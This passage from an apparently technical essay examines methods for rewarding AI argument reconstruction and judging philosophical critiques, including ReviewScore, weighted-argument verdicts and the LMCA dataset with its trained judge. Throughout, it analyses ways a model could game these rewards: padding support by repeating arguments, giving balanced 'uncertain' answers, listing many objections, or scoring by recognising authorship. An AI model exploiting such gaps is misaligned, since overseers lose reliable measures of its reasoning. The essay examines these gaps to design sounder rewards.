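The conclusion, H*a*, doesn't follow. H appears in neither premise, so they leave open whether H*a* is true. Super PACs could be doing everything the premises describe while moneyed interests lose even more power through some other channel. Betz's solution therefore has a third premise:

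3. ∃x (Rxa ∧ Gx) → Ha: if something that greatly increases its contributors' power is reshaping the election system, then moneyed interests are gaining power in it.

The proof now works. By premise 1, some Super PAC, call it *b*, is reshaping the system. By premise 2, *b* greatly increases its contributors' power. So something is doing both, which satisfies the "if" part of premise 3, and H*a* follows.

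The original text doesn't state premise 3. Its author probably assumed something like it, and it may well be true. But the argument is valid only because the person reconstructing it added that premise.

### Why any argument can be made valid

The same repair works on any argument. Take premises P₁ to Pₙ and a conclusion C, and add the premise

(P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) → C

The result is always valid. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, use this openly to put generalisations, analogies and inferences to the best explanation into valid form. Unfortunately, it also works on rubbish:

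- The bridge is green.
- If the bridge is green, most of its bolts are rusty.
- Therefore, most of its bolts are rusty.

This argument is valid, and it needs both premises. The colour of a bridge has nothing to do with its bolts, but the added conditional makes the premise about colour logically necessary. The argument would still be valid with "none of its bolts are rusty" in both places. A reward for validity gives all these arguments full marks, so it can't be used to separate good arguments from bad ones.

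Checking whether the added premise is true requires already knowing whether the conclusion is true, and on a contested question nobody knows that. In the logic these programs use, "if P then C" is false only when P is true and C is false, so when the original premises are true, the added premise is true exactly when the conclusion is. Even knowing the answer doesn't help much, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If most of the bolts happen to be rusty, the argument from the bridge's colour is valid and has true premises, so it is sound in the strict sense, but the colour is still a bad reason to believe anything about the bolts.

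A developer could instead forbid added premises. Some good arguments would still pass, such as those that disprove a guarantee with one counterexample. But the argument from the inspectors who sampled 50 bolts from all over the bridge would fail along with the one from those who looked at two in a damp corner, because neither sample entails anything about the other bolts. Forbidding additions makes more sense when the task supplies every premise. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains models on such problems, with premises given in both English and formal logic. Each step of the proof must follow from the premises it cites, so a model cannot close a gap by assuming whatever it needs.

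Still, the added premise is useful because it states the disputed step in the Super PAC argument, which the original argument left implicit. A reader can now ask whether moneyed interests already had as much power by other routes, or whether small donors have gained more, but somebody still has to decide whether the premise is true.

### Checking premises against a paper

Deciding is easier when everyone knows where to look. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, a team that includes Betz, applied reconstruction to peer reviews of AI papers. They call a reviewer's criticism misinformed if it is false or rests on a false premise about the paper. Their system handles a criticism that comes with reasons as follows:

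1. A language model writes out the premises and conclusion, in English and as formulas.
2. A solver, which is a program for logical problems, checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model tries again.
3. The model translates the formulas back into English, and a judge model checks that the result still represents the reviewer's argument. If not, the process goes back to the first step, for up to ten rounds in total.
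4. A model scores each premise from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy.

Under one counting rule, a criticism is misinformed if any of its premises scores 1 or 2. The other rule takes a weighted average.

The feedback raised the share of valid reconstructions from 90 to 100 per cent, and human raters' average score for faithfulness to the review from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5. The system can still omit parts of the review. One reviewer complained that a paper left unanswered how a model breaks a problem into parts and how it puts the solution together, but the final reconstruction includes only the first complaint. Either complaint was enough to prove that the paper lacked insight on key questions, so the proof didn't need both. Ryu and colleagues count this reconstruction as faithful, but an author who relied on it would answer only half of the criticism.

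Judging the premises went less well. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating reviews of 40 papers, and the researchers compared eight models' judgments with theirs. The models' F1 scores for spotting misinformed points, including questions that the paper already answered, ranged from 0.38 to 0.48. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.26 to 0.38. The students didn't agree very well with each other either, with a median of 0.49 on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha.

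Splitting arguments into premises brought the models' scores closer to the human scores. GPT-5's kappa with the human scores rose from 0.18 when it scored each criticism as a whole to 0.35 when it scored the premises and averaged them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.12 to 0.40. One likely reason is that a criticism often mixes true and false statements, so a single score depends on which part the scorer weighs most.

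Checking premises is feasible here because the reviewed paper is available. One reviewer noted that another technique often outperformed ReAct, a prompting method, and that the best systems combined the two. Readers can check both claims against the paper's results. The reviewer concluded that ReAct on its own was slightly less impressive. To reach that conclusion, the reconstruction needs the conditional premise that if both claims are true, ReAct on its own is slightly less impressive. The paper's results can't settle this premise, because it is a judgment about how impressed to be.

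Many of the conditionals added in peer reviews are trivial, such as the claim that a paper lacks insights if it fails to provide them. The weighted average is designed to ignore such premises. In philosophy, though, people often disagree about the conditional itself. The models also struggled with criticisms given without reasons, partly because many of these were value judgments. Their F1 scores on these criticisms ranged from 0 to 0.24.

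### Valid but unfaithful

The same reconstruction system did much worse outside peer review. Ryu and colleagues (2026) ran it on arguments from debate handbooks, newspapers and other sources. Its reconstructions were still always valid, but a judge model comparing their faithfulness with that of a new system's reconstructions preferred the old system in only 21 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. GPT-5.2, simply prompted to reconstruct the arguments, won 49 per cent with 81 per cent of its reconstructions valid, while the method judged least faithful overall produced only valid ones.

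Requiring a model to lay out a valid argument can make it misrepresent the source, because some authors argue badly. In the earlier example, the author argues that our bridge must have opened before 1950 because every bridge that opened before 1950 is due for inspection, and ours is due. To make this invalid argument valid, a model might add the premise that *only* bridges opened before 1950 are due. This would hide the author's mistake by attributing to them a claim they never made.

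The new system therefore looks for fallacies first and lets formally invalid arguments skip the validity test. It also replaces the single question about faithfulness with three: whether the premises are accurate, whether all the necessary ones are there, and whether the unnecessary ones are gone. A language model answers all three, so this part of the score again depends on a judge's opinion. The solver can check an inference but has no access to the text, and whatever compares the reconstruction with the text can make mistakes. When people checked the pairwise faithfulness comparisons, the judge model was right about 90 per cent of the time, which is good, but training could still exploit the remaining errors.

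### Three reconstructions of the philosophy argument

The weak argument from the first section moves from debate training in mathematics to debate training in philosophy. Let *m* be mathematics and *p* philosophy. K*x* means that debate training keeps a judge accurate in field *x*, A*x* means that people in *x* conduct disputes by argument, and I*x* means that debate training improves judgment in *x*. The premises are K*m* and A*m* ∧ A*p*, and the conclusion is I*p*. The second premise includes A*m* because the text says that philosophers, "too", argue, which implies that mathematicians do.

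A model could fill the gap in at least three ways:

- The general way: ∀x∀y ((Kx ∧ Ax ∧ Ay) → Iy). If debate training keeps a judge accurate in one field where people argue, it improves judgment in all of them.
- The causal way: debate training keeps a judge accurate only where critics expose errors the judge would have missed; critics who can do this in one field where people argue can do it in all of them; and wherever they do it, judgment improves.
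- The minimal way: (Km ∧ Am ∧ Ap) → Ip. If the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion.

All three make the argument valid and leave no premise unused. They are also all defensible readings, because we can't tell from the text what its author had in mind. Pirozelli and colleagues point out that one argument can have several representations. But the choice of representation affects how a reader will interpret the argument.

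The general premise is the easiest to attack. It implies that debate training improves judgment in mathematics, but in the experiment accuracy there only held steady. The causal version could be investigated, for example by testing whether critics of philosophical arguments expose errors that judges miss. The minimal premise is the hardest to refute, because *any* addition that makes the argument valid entails it, but it also gives the reader the least to investigate. If a reward combined validity with a judge's opinion of each premise, training could well favour the minimal version because it is so hard to refute.

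The choice of formulas also matters. If a model used the same letter for "keeps a judge accurate" and "improves judgment", the formulas wouldn't show that the conclusion overreaches, and the solver would accept as valid an argument that the text doesn't make.

One could at least measure how much rival reconstructions differ. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) compares arguments by the share of premises they have in common and the overlap between what their conclusions imply. The general and minimal versions share two of four distinct premises, which scores 0.5, and have the same conclusion, which scores 1. With equal weights, their similarity is 0.75. A developer could use a low score as a sign that a text is ambiguous and needs a person's attention, but the measure doesn't show which reading is better.

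Reconstruction might also be useful in combination with a citation reward, because once the agent has to state the missing premise, a judge can ask for its source. Under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s citation reward, the philosophy argument scored 0.93 if the judge exempted its conclusion. Adding an unsupported general premise that the judge thinks needs a citation lowers the score to 0.78. The agent would therefore do better to leave the premise out, unless a validity check required it to state the premise and then either support it or accept the lower score. The drawback is that original but reasonable premises would also lower the score.

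### Verdicts from weighted arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, do without validity. One language model lists arguments for and against a claim, another gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula turns the weights into a verdict. (The "neurosymbolic" in the title refers to this mixture of neural networks and explicit rules.) If the supporting arguments have weights s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined force is

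support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

The formula for the attacking arguments is the same. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and its final strength is

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack)

A strength of at least 2/3 means "true", one of at most 1/3 means "false", and anything in between means "uncertain".

Suppose the claim is that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy. The mathematics experiment gets a weight of 0.4, the observation that philosophers argue gets 0.3, and the objection that philosophy has no answer key gets 0.5. Support is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, attack is 0.5 and the strength is 0.54, so the verdict is "uncertain", which seems about right. But if the model states the point about mathematics three times in different words, support rises to 0.85 and the strength to 0.67, just enough for "true". The instructions call for unique arguments, but the formula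 doesn't detect repetition.

The method's advantage is that the arguments determine the verdict, so a reader who thinks a weight is wrong can change it and recalculate. But the reward depends on knowing the right verdict. It is 100 if the strength falls in the correct range and decreases with distance from that range. The team tested the method with Qwen3-8B on 750 claims, split almost equally between the three verdicts, and on 1,746 real-world claims. They also scored how well the weights matched an intended ranking of arguments from strong to weak, with 1 as a perfect match.

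| Method | Accuracy, balanced set (%) | Balanced accuracy, real-world claims (%) | Match with intended ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no arguments | 63.5 | 45.4 | n/a |
| Arguments with untrained weights | 58.5 | 40.6 | 0.88 |
| Weights trained on verdicts | 67.7 | 46.0 | 0.71 |
| Weights trained on verdicts, rankings and consistency | 58.4 | 46.6 | 0.92 |

Training the weights on verdicts produced the best accuracy on the balanced set, although a model fine-tuned to answer directly was close behind at 65.9 per cent. But the same training made the weights worse at ranking arguments. Adding rankings and consistency to the training fixed this but lost the accuracy gain. Freedman and colleagues suspect that noise in their synthetic data is partly responsible. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat correct verdicts as proof that a model weighs arguments well. Reinforcement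 learning for the model that writes the arguments had little effect, raising accuracy from 58.5 to 59.1 per cent on the balanced set and from 40.6 to 42.6 per cent on real-world claims.

This reward works poorly for contested questions. The "uncertain" claims in the balanced set come from a collection of debate topics, after the team removed statements of opinion, such as that governments should ban lotteries. If "uncertain" is always the right verdict on a debated claim, a model can earn the full 100 by giving one argument on each side with equal weights, whether both arguments are weak or both are excellent.

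### What the benchmarks show

Models are better at identifying the parts of an argument than at judging its quality. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 46 tasks from 33 datasets. GPT-4.1, the best overall, was given a few examples in the prompt and averaged an F1 score of 0.60 on finding claims, premises and the relations between them, 0.56 on reasoning tasks such as spotting fallacies and choosing the right implicit premise, and 0.48 on assessing argument quality. Today's models would probably score higher on all three. But assessing quality improved least with model size, so larger models may still be worse at it than at the other two.

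Training on one argument skill carries over unevenly to others. A 22-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.89 on detecting personal attacks when it was trained only on other tasks, compared with 0.91 when it was trained on that task. On marking where arguments begin and end, the scores were 0.17 and 0.27. Training a model to find arguments before training it on quality ratings didn't improve its score on those ratings, which was 0.55 either way.

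Practice at full reconstruction looks more promising. Ryu and colleagues trained small models to imitate their system's reconstructions, then trained them on seven other tasks. On legal reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 59 instead of 47, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 63 instead of 55. Gains on the other six tasks ranged from almost nothing to about 5 points. However, these models learned from finished examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward for reconstruction would have the same effect.

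Even with all of this, something still has to judge how well the premises support the conclusion. Letting the model judge this itself is risky. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a model for moral arguments that it rated highly itself, and its verdicts became more consistent but no better.

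## Can expert ratings of arguments train a judge?

A model that grades its own arguments has nothing outside itself to correct its mistakes. To correct them, people could grade some arguments by hand and train a model to reproduce their grades. This helps only if the grades reflect more than the graders' opinions. For example, someone who thinks utilitarianism is false might mark down every argument for it.

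Cooper and colleagues think graders can mostly avoid this, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on the quality of an argument for it. They add that judging one aspect at a time is sometimes easier than judging the whole, and that context helps. For example, one text in their dataset argues that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic replies with a person-affecting view, roughly that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view intuitive, so the reply looks strong. But philosophers have well-known arguments against person-affecting views, and a grader who has them in mind will rate the reply lower. If the original text had discussed those arguments, graders would know whether to count them.

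### Positions, critiques and seven scores

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset consists of position texts, critiques of those texts and ratings of the critiques. The September 2025 version had 442 positions and 951 rated critiques. By August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings in all. Topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

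In the 2025 version, books were the largest source of positions, with 168. Another 108 came from magazines, blogs and forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated a large number, had its best judge models rate them and picked from those the judges disagreed on. It also added some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Human raters didn't see where each critique came from, although they could often tell when a model had written it. A short position and critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

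Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a patient reader can pin down what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
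- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, starting from strength × centrality and adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

The rubric is quite precise about some of these, such as centrality. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75 per cent chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because without X the chance of Z falls by a third, from 75 to 50 per cent.

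The rubric also gives little credit for objections that are easy to write. Suppose the position text is this weak argument: debate training will improve judgment in philosophy because it kept a judge accurate in mathematics, and philosophers argue too. "The argument does not justify its claims" would get a strength of about 0, because it fits almost any argument. "Most philosophers would doubt this" would also get 0, because the rubric does not count appeals to authority. A better critique would explain why a result about algebra might not carry over to moral intuitions. Its centrality would be close to 1, because the argument relies on the unstated assumption that the result does carry over. Its strength would depend on how much the difference between the fields matters.

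### The objection that fooled Opus 4

One of the largest errors that Claude Opus 4 made on the dataset concerns Aunt Dahlia, whose beliefs are all true and include the belief that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The mistaken objection, that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought", got these scores:

| Dimension | Three human raters | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
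| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4's judgments matched the raters' on everything a reader can assess without working out whether the objection is right. It correctly described the premise as "grammatically descriptive", which is why the objection fails, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and praised the critique as devastating.

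Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Training a model against a judge like Opus 4 would reward incorrect objections of this kind, which are clear, confident and aimed at the argument's main point.

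### Measuring a judge against the raters

Testing a judge by the average squared difference between its scores and the raters' rewards cautious guesses near the average. In 2025, only a few leading models did better on this measure than a judge that gives every critique the dataset's average score, a bit over 0.3.

Cooper and colleagues therefore look at whether a judge ranks critiques of the same position in the right order. Their weighted pairwise ranking error assigns a loss to every pair of critiques. The loss is 0 if the judge ranks the pair in the same order as the human, the gap between the human's two overall scores if it reverses them, and half the gap if it rates them equally. The error for a position is the average loss over its pairs, and the error for the dataset is the average over positions.

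Suppose a human gives critiques A, B and C overall scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2:

| Pair | Human's gap | Judge's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | reversed | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.8 | correct | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | correct | 0 |

The error is 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17. If the judge had reversed only B and C, it would have been 0.1. Reversing two critiques with scores of 0.45 and 0.43 costs only 0.02, which seems right, since so small a gap may be noise. Random ratings scored 0.173 on the 2025 dataset, and GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080. (Extended reasoning made little difference to the models' scores.)

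The ranking error uses only the overall scores. Comparing judges on the separate dimensions is harder because raters who agree on a verdict can split it differently between strength and centrality. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion is trivial. One rater reads the critique as an attack on approval voting as a whole, and gives it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another reads it as an attack only on the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and gives it a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. They differ by 0.9 on both dimensions but agree that the critique does little damage. Multiplying the scores gives 0.1 in both cases, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product.

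The product goes into a second measure, which covers the whole rating:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term here is the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human's. If the human rates a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count, because the other ratings are unreliable. Opus 4's scores for the mistaken objection differed from those of Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

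### How far the raters agree

Both measures treat human ratings as the standard, so it matters whether the raters agree with each other. The team tested this on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52 critiques, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23, without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

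The table gives each group's distance from the average final rating, using the second measure. The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest.

| | Raters before discussion | Raters after discussion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081–0.127 | 0.058–0.069 | 0.169 |
| The 23 that all six rated | 0.064–0.149 | 0.044–0.065 | 0.153 |

This comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because each rater's final scores are part of the average and the raters had spent hours influencing each other. Scores from before any discussion give a fairer test. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did, with losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on smaller sets. People in this group clearly shared a standard that the best model of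 the time had not fully learned.

Many of the early disagreements arose because raters read a position differently or misjudged by eye how much of a critique was correct. After the discussion, all raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques that had divided them. In one case, raters with opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was right ended up largely agreeing on the critique's strength. This is what we would expect if the thesis is right, although it is only one case.

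Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters understood the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique objects that, on this view, a person born without legs is free to walk around but a person whose government removed their legs at birth is not, which seems odd. All four raters whose scores Cooper and colleagues give agreed that this objection addresses the core of the claim, but their overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison. Here the rating does depend on the kind of intuition that also drives people's conclusions.

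The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices, and under the rubric, points that a position's author must already have considered earn little credit. The raters disagreed about how far this rule applied to the critique, and gave overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

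Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes the task much less subjective, but not fully objective. That seems fair. They also found that score differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the scale sometimes had no identifiable reason. A judge trained on these scores is unlikely to tell a 0.5 from a 0.6, and a model rewarded for such differences may be learning from noise.

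### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, of which LMCA makes up 60 per cent. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, makes up 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about a model's interactions with near copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, random guessing would score 40 per cent on DTBench. Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent, so DTBench can do little to distinguish the best models.

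For the index, LMCA no longer uses the ranking error. Epoch AI describes the new score as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. A judge that gave every critique half the experts' average rating would still score 100.

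No real judge should get 100, because the ratings contain noise. From the agreement between raters, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a judge whose ratings were as good as possible would score about 85. On ACCoRD and DTBench, a perfect model should score 100 or very close to it. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027, after which it would be of little use for comparing the best models.

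A high LMCA score doesn't necessarily show good judgment. In the 2025 dataset, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. A judge that recognised who wrote a critique could therefore do fairly well without following the argument. Cooper and colleagues wrote at the time that good scores might not be that hard to achieve "in meaningless ways". This is a greater concern for a model trained on the ratings, because training will reinforce any pattern that helps predict them.

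### Training a judge on the ratings

A general-purpose model with the rubric in its prompt can already act as a judge, but it is slow and expensive. It writes out its reasoning each time, and its ratings vary between attempts, so a developer has to average several. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from the LMCA project, describes a cheaper method. The team asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9.

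Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The team averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. If the model gives 7 a probability of 50 per cent, 8 a probability of 30 per cent and 6 a probability of 20 per cent, the rating is 7.1. The same critique always gets the same rating, so one pass through the model is enough.

This also makes training easier, because training on digits requires only the experts' ratings. Training a model on written-out reasoning would require experts to write exemplary reasoning for every critique, which takes far more effort than rating it.

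For each critique, the target is a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating:

target(k) ∝ exp(−(k − r)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here k is a digit, r is the expert's rating on the same scale and σ sets the width of the curve. If r = 4 and σ = 1, the target probabilities are 40 per cent for 4, about 24 per cent each for 3 and 5, and about 5 per cent each for 2 and 6. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these targets by minimising the cross-entropy, −Σ target(k) × log p(k), where p(k) is the model's probability for the digit k.

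A model trained only to get the average right could produce a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which isn't a sensible way to rate a middling critique. The curve avoids this. It also penalizes near misses less than large ones, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

In a small preliminary test, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher when it answered with a single digit (0.108) than when it wrote out its reasoning (0.100). The error of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, rose more without written reasoning, from 0.050 to 0.065.

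The team then divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and trained the judge on each division for three epochs, or passes through the training data. The error on the test critiques fell in all five. Training closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five divisions, the team also tried training for twelve epochs:

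| Ranking error, one division | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer training cut the error in English by about half, with only 262 training critiques compared with 343 in the three-epoch run. By the end, the judge reproduced the training ratings almost perfectly. Its error on unseen critiques also fell, which suggests that it wasn't just memorising. However, this result comes from a single split of the data, and the error of 0.053 isn't directly comparable with the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 achieved in the preliminary test, which used different critiques.

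### What the judge learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The untrained Qwen gave the 58 model-written ones an average of 0.72 and rated 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or above. It gave the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62 and rated 10 per cent of them at 0.9 or above. After training, the judge rated none of the 100 at 0.9 or above.

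A judge could also achieve this by marking every critique down, but that wouldn't change their order. The ranking error also fell, so the judge must have become better at telling some critiques apart.

It is less clear how training helped. Untrained models may mistake fluency and confidence for quality. If so, training could have helped just by making Qwen ignore the style of model-written text. But the weak model-written critiques were also unusually deceptive. Some were in the dataset because other judge models had overrated them, so Qwen's mistakes may partly reflect how the team chose the critiques. The team considers this selection effect fairly weak, since nobody picked the critiques to fool Qwen specifically.

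To test whether the judge depended on wording, the team had the critiques rewritten and translated into Mandarin. On the rewrites, the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, and its ratings hardly changed. The untrained Qwen's ratings hardly changed either, so stability under paraphrase alone is not evidence of good judgment. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions, although the twelve-epoch run suggests that this was partly because training had stopped too early.

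These tests rule out that the judge merely memorised phrases, but it may still rely on cues that survive rewriting and translation. For example, critiques with a concrete counterexample are probably better on average, so a judge could learn to reward counterexamples without checking whether they refute the argument. A harder test would pair critiques that have the same structure and confidence but differ in whether the objection is right, like the two objections about Aunt Dahlia.

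The concentration on bad critiques also limits the judge's usefulness as a reward. Early in training, when a model writes many bad critiques, a judge that recognises them is very useful. Later, most of the model's critiques may be respectable, and the judge then has to separate good ones from excellent ones, where there is the least evidence of its skill.

### From a judge to a reward

The judge rates objections, so a developer could use it directly to train a model that writes objections. Rewarding a research report takes another step. One possibility is to have other models write objections to the report's main argument, let the judge rate them, and set

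reward = 1 − rating of the best objection

Suppose the best objection to the philosophy argument scores 0.8, so the agent earns 0.2. If the agent instead concludes that it is still unclear whether debate training would help in philosophy, the same objection barely applies and the reward rises. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s citation reward, by contrast, gave the careless and careful conclusions the same score. The drawback is that nobody can raise a strong objection to a report that concludes nothing, so the agent would also need some reward for answering the question.

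Scoring new text this way is plausible. Cooper and colleagues already have models write new critiques of LMCA positions, then ask another model to rate each one using the rubric and, for instance, three rated critiques of the same position. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate. But an agent's report on a new topic would come without any rated critiques, so the judge would have less context.

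Nobody had optimised a model against the trained judge when *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* appeared. The team calls this the natural next step and expects reward hacking to be a major challenge. Nobody seems to have tried it since. Some people oppose trying it. For example, williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weakness at this sort of reasoning is a large part of what keeps current models safe.

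In the closest experiment, by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, a model rewarded its own moral arguments. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The judging prompt drew on 15 dimensions of argument quality, but the reward came only from the overall preference. The model's verdicts still got no better. This result doesn't fully apply to the LMCA judge, because the self-judging model never learned from expert ratings and its standard could shift as it trained. A fixed judge avoids that shift, but its blind spots remain throughout training. Nagori (2026) found in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* that models trained on cheap substitutes for such judges' criteria learned to copy their source texts.

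A model trained against the LMCA rubric would likely be able to exploit it by listing ten objections to raise the odds that one succeeds. Under the rubric, adding bad arguments to a good one shouldn't normally lower the product of strength and centrality, even if nine-tenths of the critique is wrong. This is reasonable when a person buries one excellent point among several poor ones, but a model could learn to write this way routinely. Errors and padding do lower the overall score, but in the rubric's own example, a perfect refutation in a waffly, error-laden critique might still get 0.5. A judge that answers with one digit, without writing anything out, may also struggle to check all ten objections.

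### A small circle of raters

The main objection is that LMCA may record the taste of one person and a few colleagues. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the current one. The current version has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating, and more than half have only one. Cooper and three of the other five raters from the 2025 version now work at Redwood Research. One of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld, who is also a rater. If the raters share assumptions, for example about which thought experiments are worth taking seriously, they would agree often even if those assumptions were unsound, and a judge trained on their ratings would learn the same assumptions.

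Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are still somewhat subjective and that other raters might have produced different results. But they essentially argue that the ratings depend less on opinion than one might expect. Under the rubric, raters should consider what people in general would find intuitive, as well as their own intuitions. Differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences of intuition. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judge models.

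These points are stronger evidence against carelessness than against narrowness, since people who share intuitions can be expected to disagree about them rarely. A simple test would be to have philosophers from other traditions rate a sample of the critiques blind, but this is missing. If a Kantian and a Catholic natural law theorist came about as close to Cooper's ratings as Oesterheld did, the charge of narrowness would be much weaker.

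Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that judgments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective, so several different ratings of an argument can be valid. This is a reason not to look for a single standard. They want datasets to keep each person's ratings instead of merging them, partly so that minority views survive. They reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that only 24 included individual ratings. For 45, they found no information about who the annotators were, and only five had annotators chosen to balance a characteristic such as political ideology or gender.

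LMCA is more open than most of these datasets. It names its raters and keeps each person's original scores, even after revisions. It also focuses on whether an objection succeeds, whereas many of the others measure persuasiveness, which probably varies more with the audience. Some disagreements are mistakes rather than minority perspectives worth preserving. For example, a rater may overlook a possible reading of a text, which an hour of discussion can correct. Disagreements that remain after discussion are better candidates for preserving.

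A judge that gives probabilities for ten digits could represent those differences. The four overall scores for the objection to ethnic quotas average 0.42. Training the judge on a bell curve centred there would teach it that the objection is middling. Two of the raters thought roughly that, but the other two disagreed sharply, giving it 0.13 and 0.70. If the target followed all four scores, the judge would learn to spread its probabilities on objections like this one, and a developer could give such objections less weight in the reward. That requires several ratings per critique from people with different views. At ten minutes each, one outside philosopher could rate all 1,461 critiques in about 240 hours.

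## Can a critic be trained to find the step that fails?

A rating of a critique measures how good the objection is. To repair its argument, an agent also needs an explanation of which step fails and why. A critic is a model that reads an argument and identifies the faulty step.

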